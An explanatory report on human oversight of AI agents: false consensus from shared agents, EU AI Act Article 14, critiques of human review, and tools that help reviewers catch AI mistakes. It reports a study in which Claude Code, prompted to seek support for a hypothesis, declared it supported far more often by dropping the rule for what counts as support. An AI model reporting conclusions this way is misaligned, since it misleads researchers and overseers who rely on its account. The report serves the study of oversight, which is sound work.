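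It is also unclear how much an ordinary agent influences people's choices, since nobody normally tells it to argue for a side. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they used a single task with synthetic data. When they ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent can have consistent preferences on these decisions. It may not argue for them as hard, in which case 72 points would overestimate its influence in everyday use. But an agent that simply goes ahead with its preferred method, as the purchasing manager's did, does even less to prompt the user to consider another.

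### When many analysts use the same agent

A choice that does no harm in one report can mislead people when many analysts make it for the same reason. Suppose 20 teams study the same advice service, and each has to choose between two defensible methods. The service appears to work under method A but not under method B. If the teams split evenly, ten reports will support each conclusion, and a reader can see that the answer depends on the method.

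Now suppose all 20 teams use an agent that favours A and follow it 86% of the time. About 17 reports will find that the service works. Each team made a defensible choice, but a reader would probably take the agreement as strong evidence, even though most of it came from one agent's preference. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research, where people may use AI to help judge whether AI is safe.

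*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found less uniformity in agents' research than this argument would suggest. The study built on a project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each without human help, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

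| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statistical models per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Models with no clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Models with a clear negative effect | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Models with a clear positive effect | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many models as Codex or the human teams. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones. The agents did show some signs of narrowing. Claude Code had few positive results, and Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both agents' results differed from the human ones in the same direction, perhaps because they tended to combine the same questions.

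The two studies counted different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with an agent picking the same five options in 91% of runs. Claude Code could try 53 models in Alizadeh's task because it was free to report many results, while Anthropic's analysts had to settle on one estimate. An agent may explore widely and still favour the same option whenever it has to choose. The tasks and the versions of Claude also differed.

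Alizadeh and colleagues found a bigger problem in how an agent drew conclusions from its estimates. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the rule for what would count as support. A milder prompt, which gave the agents an anti-immigration point of view, changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. By contrast, human researchers with stronger prior views on immigration had tended to reach estimates that fitted those views.

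So an agent's preferences can threaten independent research, but people's own preferences already did. How much agents add to the problem also depends on how many researchers use them. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March, 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

Neither experiment tested the false-consensus argument directly. Alizadeh's agents worked without people, and Anthropic's analysts worked with agents whose leanings varied at random, which would tend to make the analysts' choices differ more. To test the argument directly, researchers could give the same data to many human teams, let half of them use the same ordinary agent, and check whether those teams' conclusions were more alike than the other teams'.

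## Can laws and policies rely on a human overseer?

A law can require an organisation to put a person in charge of an AI system, but it can't ensure that the person will spot the system's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act is a prominent example. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, mentions automation bias by name, but the rule doesn't apply yet and won't cover most of the open-ended tasks in the earlier sections.

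### What Article 14 requires

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build these measures into the system or tell the organisation using it what to do.

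Overseers must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, and the article mentions automation bias in this requirement.

People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the ready-made checks were limited, but the participants still missed most of the silent defects.

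When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

### When does it apply, and to what?

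The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool that a benefits office buys in 2026 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for almost four years.

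The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Developers and organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) groups the listed uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within these areas count as high-risk. Comparing hinge suppliers, writing software, brainstorming and searching the research literature are not among them. If the programmer at the furniture company used a coding agent to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool would be high-risk, but building it wouldn't make the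 coding agent high-risk.

General assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. On that reading, the Act could cover some popular chatbots. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

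Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

### Which condition fails when a caseworker lacks context?

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on these with five more practical preconditions, three for monitoring a system and two for intervening. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer isn't enough.

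In an invented example, a public office uses AI to draft decisions on sickness benefit. One draft refuses a claim because the applicant missed two medical assessments. It gives both dates correctly and cites the right rule. But the applicant had phoned to say that she was in hospital, and the clerk who took the call recorded it in a phone log that neither the AI nor the caseworker can access. The caseworker is conscientious and has plenty of time.

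| Precondition | Related condition in Sterz and colleagues | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | Knowledge | Fails, because the call isn't in the file |
| She notices it | Knowledge | There is nothing to notice |
| She interprets it correctly | Knowledge | She knows that a hospital stay excuses an absence, but has no reason to think of it |
| She is able and willing to act | Power, self-control, intention | Met |
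| A workable intervention exists | Power | Met, because she can reverse the draft |

She can correct the mistake only if every step succeeds. The chance of a correction (q in the checking rule, extended to include putting the problem right) is therefore the product of five chances, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Suppose the relevant information is available in 30% of wrong refusals and every other step succeeds 90% of the time. Then

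0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20

Training that made the other four steps perfect would raise the result only to 0.30. Making the information available 90% of the time, with no other change, would raise it to 0.59.

The caseworker may well have all five abilities in Article 14. She understands the tool, knows about automation bias, can interpret and reverse its output, and can stop it. But these abilities all concern the AI system, and she is missing a fact about the applicant. A court could still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a tool without the phone log, or that Article 26's duty to support overseers includes giving them access to it. However, an office could check for all five abilities without noticing that she lacks this information.

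Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it prevent more harm.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

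Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human reviewers can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that people mostly can't. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. Governments feel safe adopting these systems, and when something goes wrong, suppliers and agencies can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch it.

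Evidence supports the first part of the argument. Much of that evidence comes from people using predictions such as risk scores, but the experiments on code and permission prompts suggest the problem extends to newer systems. The second part is an inference, because a survey of policies can show what they require, but not whether agencies would have rejected the same systems without a reviewer, or who is blamed afterwards. Researchers could test the point about blame by describing the same wrongful refusal to different people, with and without a caseworker's signature, and asking who was responsible.

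Green's concern is plausible, and others who work on oversight share it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy association IAPP, quotes the researcher Johannes Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

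In one case, EU rules let human review replace another safeguard. Since August 2026, organisations have had to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Texts that have had substantive human review are exempt, according to *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026). This gives publishers a reason to call a quick read a substantive review.

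*Essential Services*, a list of examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, classifies a tool that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a caseworker makes the decision. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker "must review the relevant information in the reports" first. But if caseworkers used these summaries the way people use search summaries, many would never open the reports.

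This exemption also seems inconsistent with the Commission's treatment of visa files, where a sorting tool can be exempt only if it doesn't filter out or hide documents or label them as more or less useful. A summary selects what the caseworker reads first, even though the full reports remain available. The Commission has a stronger reason to exempt a tool that summarises the caseworker's own conversation with an applicant, because she was there and has the context to notice what is missing.

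On the central point, however, the Commission has avoided the mistake Green describes. Under the draft, a developer can't exempt a high-risk system simply by adding a human reviewer.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Green's critique concerns whether people can oversee a system today. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they will get worse at it, because long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They combine several effects that an organisation would need to treat differently:

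| Effect | What it would look like in the benefits office | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Skills fade | An experienced caseworker forgets how to assess a difficult claim herself | Regular cases without AI |
| Skills never form | A new caseworker has only ever approved drafts | Training on whole cases before using the tool |
| People lose track | A caseworker can't say why she approved the last ten drafts | Breaks and rotation between tasks |

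The second effect could be the most serious for the refused claim, because a loss of skill can also become a loss of context. A caseworker who used to handle claims herself might check with the front desk because she remembers that applicants often phone it. Someone who has only seen the tool's drafts may not know that the phone log exists.

The paper is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's research, which links prolonged use of AI or automation to weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance. Some of this research is only loosely related to oversight. For example, the paper cites early evidence that people who write essays with AI have lower brain connectivity, which is weak evidence of whether a caseworker would question a wrong refusal.

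Mitchell and her co-authors infer from such findings that current agents are making oversight worse. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's feedback to train later models, so if users approve bad work, those models could learn to produce more of it.

Evidence from earlier sections doesn't settle whether working with AI makes people worse at catching mistakes. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new users did, and Awan found that code review had become looser in projects with and without agents. Neither study measured skill, and people who are good at working with agents may be more likely to keep using them. A direct test would assign some caseworkers to work with AI drafts and others to work without them for a year, then have both groups review the same files with planted mistakes.

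### What is oversight good for if it misses mistakes?

Human oversight has purposes other than catching mistakes, though critics mostly judge it by the mistakes it catches. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes the AI Act's requirement as a choice to give humans primacy despite doubts about whether they can oversee machines properly. On this view, the requirement expresses respect for human autonomy. But if a caseworker can't assess the drafts she approves, her primacy is only formal.

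Human review does catch visible failures, as it did in Dissanayake's experiment. A caseworker would probably notice a letter addressed to the wrong person or a refusal with no stated reason.

The prospect of review could also deter carelessness. A supplier may test its tool more thoroughly if it expects caseworkers to complain, and a manager may hesitate to order a rushed rollout if somebody has to sign each decision. This is a plausible argument rather than an empirical finding. Review also deters carelessness only if it is likely to expose the problem, because a supplier has little to fear from a reviewer who can't see what is missing.

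Naming a responsible person helps applicants get wrong decisions corrected, because they know whom to contact and that person can reverse the decision. But it is unfair to blame the caseworker for missing a fact her employer kept from her. One way to avoid this is to separate the duty to correct a decision from liability for the mistake. The caseworker would have to fix a wrong refusal, while the office and its supplier would be liable for the system that produced it and hid the evidence.

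An appeal can help even when the original review was useless, because the applicant supplies the missing context, such as a stay in hospital. But applicants have to realise that the decision is wrong and have the energy to fight it.

Suppose an office sends 1,000 draft refusals to its caseworkers and 50 are wrong. If the caseworkers correct 20% of the wrong ones, they fix ten. If a quarter of the other 40 people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, another eight are fixed, which leaves 32 people without money they were entitled to. If the caseworkers could have seen the phone log, they would have fixed about 30 at the start.

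### Which remedies would help?

Proposals for improving on this differ mainly in who has to act.

| Remedy | What it could do about the phone call | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Make the tool show which records it searched | The developer may not know what other records the office keeps |
| Testing the caseworker and the tool together | Measure how many wrong refusals get through | It covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant |
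| Oversight by institutions | Reveal that refusals for missed assessments often fail on appeal | Some people are harmed before the pattern appears |
| Automated checks | Compare every refusal with the phone log | They need access to the log, and can't settle judgment calls |

Article 14 relies mostly on the first. That makes sense for stop buttons and clear displays, which only the developer can build, but the people who know which facts matter often work in the office.

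Green proposed moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, but public review takes time, and an agency could still present weak evidence.

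Institutions can also see patterns that a caseworker can't. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review many cases and change the tool or the work around it. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording when people override an AI and using patterns of disagreement to improve it. But an override log contains only the mistakes that someone noticed, so the office should also study successful appeals.

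Regulators may need to do some of the testing themselves. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that two groups advising the European Commission called in November for independent capacity to evaluate models, along with "meaningful human oversight". Evaluating a model without the people who use it would not show how many of its mistakes a caseworker lets through.

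Automated checks can be much better than people at finding mistakes with recognisable signs, as an automated check was in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. But a second AI that reads the same incomplete file will probably approve the same refusal. Somebody also has to choose what the check looks for and take responsibility for what it misses.

Testing the caseworkers and the tool together seems the best place to start, because it shows whether the other remedies are needed and whether they worked. The test need not be expensive. Suppose the office plants 40 wrong refusals among ordinary drafts over a few weeks, makes sure that none goes out, and finds that caseworkers corrected eight. The estimated correction rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%, which is precise enough to rule out a rate of half or more.

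The planted cases should include some where the decisive fact lies outside the file, or the test will measure only how carefully people read. The office should also count how often caseworkers reverse sound decisions, and compare their results with those of the tool alone. If caseworkers correct few mistakes, the office could give them the phone log or stop using the tool. It could also let the tool draft only approvals. A person would then write every refusal, starting from the file and perhaps phoning the applicant.

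## What makes people check more carefully, and what does it cost?

The most promising remedies show people what an AI chose and what it could have chosen instead, though the best evidence for them comes from a small experiment with programmers. Warnings and compulsory questions can reduce overreliance, but they sometimes make people reject good suggestions as well as bad ones. Nearly all of these remedies also take time.

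Remedies differ in which part of the checking rule they change.

| What the remedy changes | Example | Effect in the checking rule |
|---|---|---|
| The starting belief | A statement that the AI may be wrong | Raises p |
| The cost of checking | A filter that puts doubtful cases first | Lowers c, the effort of checking |
| The context available | A list of the AI's choices and the alternatives | Raises q |
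| The moment of decision | A question the reviewer must answer before accepting | Changes none of the terms, but makes the reviewer stop and think |

A pause on its own won't help the purchasing manager if she doesn't know that her agent ignored defect rates, because she would only spend longer thinking about the same incomplete report.

### Do warnings and statements of uncertainty help?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared plain AI advice with three altered versions. They asked about 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and to estimate how many objects were in the jars shown in two photographs. People answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

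One version added a disclaimer telling people to verify the information. Another highlighted the words the model had generated with the lowest confidence. The third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending. The table covers only logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Unstated answer |
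|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Didn't follow the AI when it was wrong | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Highlighting and the unstated answer both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People in these groups also followed less of the good advice, although that drop could be due to chance. They seem to have become more cautious in general rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

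Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance. People who saw it followed good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.17 times for those who saw plain advice. None of the three versions improved the balance on the jars. Bo and colleagues also made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and about two would look significant by chance even if nothing worked. A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help people identify the wrong ones, and the researchers expect people to learn to ignore it.

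People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right decision.

Highlighting may have failed partly because a model's uncertainty about its next word is different from uncertainty about whether its answer is right. A plain statement such as "I'm not sure, but..." is easier to understand. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such statements in 2024 and found that they reduced overreliance, according to *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025). In Steyvers' experiment, though, people who had reason to doubt the AI often didn't know enough to find a better answer. A statement of uncertainty is most useful to someone who can act on it, for example by looking something up or asking a colleague.

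### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and required pauses interrupt hasty judgments. A doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

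Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on the plans that many AI tools now write before they start work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers planted a fault, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the drafts for those tasks had the same fault.

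Each person worked under one of four conditions. In the assumptions condition, people picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, choosing from suggested answers or writing their own. In the what-if condition, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the fault or correctly reported no problem.

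| Condition | People | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Both | 59 | Second highest | In between | Second lowest |
| No prompt | 60 | Second lowest | In between | Highest |
| What-if | 50 | Lowest | Highest | Second highest |
| **Significant differences** | | Assumptions better than what-if | Assumptions better than what-if | None |

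The assumptions exercise did better than the what-if exercise, but no exercise did significantly better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but that claim is too strong without a clear difference from the group that had no prompt.

The effect was also modest. The reported effect sizes imply that the two exercises differed by at most about 19 percentage points in overreliance and 12 in accuracy. They also imply that the tests treated each person's five tasks as if five different people had done them, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

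A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the groups in the opposite order from the table. It put accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if. It also found that people judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones, while the raw results showed the reverse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers, but the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for any of the exercises.

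If the assumptions exercise does work, the suggested answers may matter more than the pause. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step, which gave people some context, including ideas that might not have occurred to them. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. After doing the exercise, they noticed that the plan relied on information that wasn't in the source material.

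People's opinions of the exercises were a poor guide to how well they worked. People who did both exercises gave the questions higher ratings for helpfulness than people who did only one, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

### Showing what the AI could have done instead

When a language model writes code, it builds the text from small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives several possible tokens a probability, but the programmer normally sees only the one it picked. HILDE, a coding assistant built by Anaya González and colleagues, shows some of the others. It works in six steps:

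1. The programmer asks for code, and the model returns it along with other tokens it considered at each point.
2. The model writes out what the line would look like with each alternative.
3. A second model explains how each alternative differs from the original and classes the difference as significant, minor or incorrect.
4. HILDE highlights the few places where an alternative would make a significant difference.
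5. The programmer opens a highlighted place, reads the alternatives and keeps the original or picks another.
6. If the programmer picks another, the model rewrites the code that follows. HILDE generates ten versions and keeps the one closest to the original.

Suppose the programmer at the furniture company needs to store customers' passwords. The model suggests scrambling them with SHA-256, a fast method that would let a thief test guesses quickly. HILDE highlights that choice and offers scrypt, which is deliberately slow, with a note on why it is safer. A programmer who had never heard of scrypt would now know there was a decision to make.

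The third step is important because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what matters. It is often high for trivial choices, such as variable names, and low for popular code that is unsafe. Anaya González and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain code was no better than highlighting nothing.

The team tested HILDE with 18 people, 16 of them students, who rated their own knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5 on average. Each person did two short tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code but didn't tell participants to focus on security.

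| | Ordinary assistant | HILDE |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws, on average | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Deliberate repairs of security flaws, in total | 12 | 30 |
| Time before accepting a suggestion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Time per task | 396 seconds | 515 seconds |
| Confidence in the solution, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

People left 31% fewer flaws in their code with HILDE than with an ordinary assistant, a statistically significant difference. Offering more versions of the code didn't have the same benefit on its own. The ordinary assistant's versions often resembled each other, and some participants took the repetition as a sign that the code was right. One assumed a pattern was "standard procedure" because it kept appearing. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely.

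HILDE had an advantage in the comparison because its designers had tuned its instructions towards security, which was also the outcome they measured. So the experiment shows that alternatives help when someone has already decided what kind of problem to look for.

HILDE also can't help with an option it doesn't show. In one task, the code had to stop users from opening files outside a permitted folder, but a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, could get around the restriction. Nobody using HILDE closed that gap, but one person using the ordinary assistant did after reading the documentation.

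The same approach could help with the hinge report if the agent showed that another weighting would produce a different winner. This version would be harder to build because no single word in the report marks the decision to weight the criteria equally.

### What do reviewers ask for?

An accept-or-reject button is little use to a reviewer who is undecided. In *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had six people design products with an experimental chat tool that suggested ways to organise the conversation, such as starting a separate branch for a new topic. Participants found the choice between accepting and rejecting each suggestion too limiting. One wanted to "put it in another branch and leave it for now". Another worried that people would become mere validators who click "accept", and a third wanted changes to the AI's output to leave a visible record. The study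 is too small to show what improves oversight, but it gives designers ideas to test.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had marked students' work before. An AI had marked 82 answers, and participants had 20 minutes to oversee it, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they later agreed was inefficient. The participants then designed, on paper, an interface that would have helped them.

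| What they wanted | What they put in their designs |
|---|---|
| A clear role | No "accept" button for each answer, and a reminder to stop after a set time |
| An understanding of the AI | Certainty scores, and highlights on the words that decided a mark |
| Work that matters | A separate area for borderline cases, so that no student fails unfairly |
| Contact with others | A place to share odd answers with colleagues, and an AI they could talk to |

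Two of the four groups dropped the accept-or-reject decision for individual answers, and one of these also separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants felt that buttons for each answer drew them back into marking. Dropping the decision makes sense if the job is to find patterns in the AI's mistakes. But if it makes a single mistake harder to correct, people could flag fewer errors, as the workers in *Bias in the Loop* did when corrections took more effort.

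Faas and colleagues didn't test the designs, and some carry risks. A reviewer who starts with the AI's least certain marks may never reach the confident ones that are wrong. The researchers also warn that a human-like AI could make reviewers more biased. The area for borderline cases looks safer because it directs attention to decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### One review of the hinge report

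Suppose the purchasing manager is about to sign a two-year contract for 40,000 hinges a year and wants to review her agent's report first. The figures below are invented.

Before she reads the report, she asks the agent to list the choices it made, with an alternative for each, and to leave out its recommendation. It lists its criteria, its sources, the March cut-off for prices and the equal weights. The list may be incomplete, so she checks it against problems her company has had before. She remembers a batch of faulty hinges and sees that defect rates aren't among the criteria.

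Next, she ranks the choices by how much a mistake would cost and how hard it would be to undo. An outdated price is easy to correct, because every supplier will quote a current one before she signs. But if she picks a supplier with a high defect rate, she will be stuck with it for two years, so she puts defects at the top of her list.

She then writes down her own view before reading the recommendation: "Defects matter more than product range, because each faulty hinge costs us €25 to replace." The agent recommends firm A, which charges €2.00 per hinge, over firm B, which charges €2.30.

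Finally, she works out what evidence would show that the recommendation is wrong. Firm A saves her €0.30 per hinge, so it is the worse choice if its defect rate is higher than firm B's by more than

0.30 / 25 = 1.2 percentage points

She has bought from both firms before, so she asks the workshop for its records. About 2.5% of firm A's hinges were faulty, compared with 0.8% of firm B's, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Choosing firm A would save €12,000 a year on price but add €17,000 in replacement costs, so she chooses firm B. If the gap had been half a percentage point, she would have followed the agent's advice.

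The steps have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| List the choices and alternatives | Some. People left fewer security flaws in code with HILDE. Identifying assumptions worked better than considering what-ifs, but not clearly better than no prompt |
| Rank them by stakes and reversibility | Indirect. People followed fewer wrong maze routes when more money was at stake, but those experiments didn't test ranking |
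| Write down one's own view first | Unclear. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, so it had no comparison group |
| Seek evidence that would show the AI wrong | Indirect. Most people who missed a defect in Dissanayake's experiment never ran a test that could expose it, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to look for one |

Writing down a view may protect people less than it seems to. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already stated a preference often switched when the agent disagreed. The manager's note is more useful because it includes a reason and a cost, which she can compare with the agent's argument. None of these experiments tested the four steps together.

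### The cost in time, fatigue and rejected advice

People took about two minutes (30%) longer per task with HILDE, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the average number of flaws covers both tasks each person did with a tool, they spent about three extra minutes for every flaw avoided. That extra time is easier to justify for a system that stores customers' passwords than for a prototype that nobody will use next week.

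Suppose the manager's review takes 25 minutes. If she thinks the report has a 10% chance of a serious mistake and the review would catch half of such mistakes, it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than

25 / (0.10 × 0.5) = 500 minutes

or a little over eight hours of work. A two-year contract easily passes that test, but most of her weekly reports wouldn't.

Spending more time on advice doesn't guarantee better judgment. In the jar task, people who had to work out the AI's answer for themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, as people who got plain advice. Yet they didn't get better at balancing acceptance of good advice with rejection of bad advice. The disclaimer added the least time and was the only version to improve that balance on the logic questions.

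Fatigue is harder to measure in short experiments. People did not report a significantly greater overall workload with HILDE or with the exercises on AI plans, but those sessions lasted no more than about 90 minutes. In the marking workshops, some participants felt bored, tired or useless after 20 minutes of oversight. A question that people find helpful five times in an hour may become one they click through without thinking when it appears 50 times a day, as happens with permission prompts.

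The cost that is easiest to overlook is good advice that people reject. On the jars, 91% of people moved towards good advice when they saw it plainly, but only 67% did so when they had to finish the calculation themselves. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting followed 14 percentage points less good advice than people who saw plain advice, and resisted 18 points more bad advice. If those differences are real and both kinds of mistake cost the same, highlighting helps only when the share of wrong advice, b, satisfies

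18 × b > 14 × (1 − b)

so b must be above about 44%. For the unstated answer, the threshold is about 30%. These shares apply only to cases where the AI and the person disagree, but many deployed systems are probably wrong less often than that even then.

Highlighting starts to help at a lower error rate if accepting bad advice does more damage than rejecting good advice. If it does five times as much damage, highlighting helps once more than about 13% of the advice is wrong. An organisation could therefore leave routine faults to automated checks and keep compulsory questions for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as signing a two-year contract.
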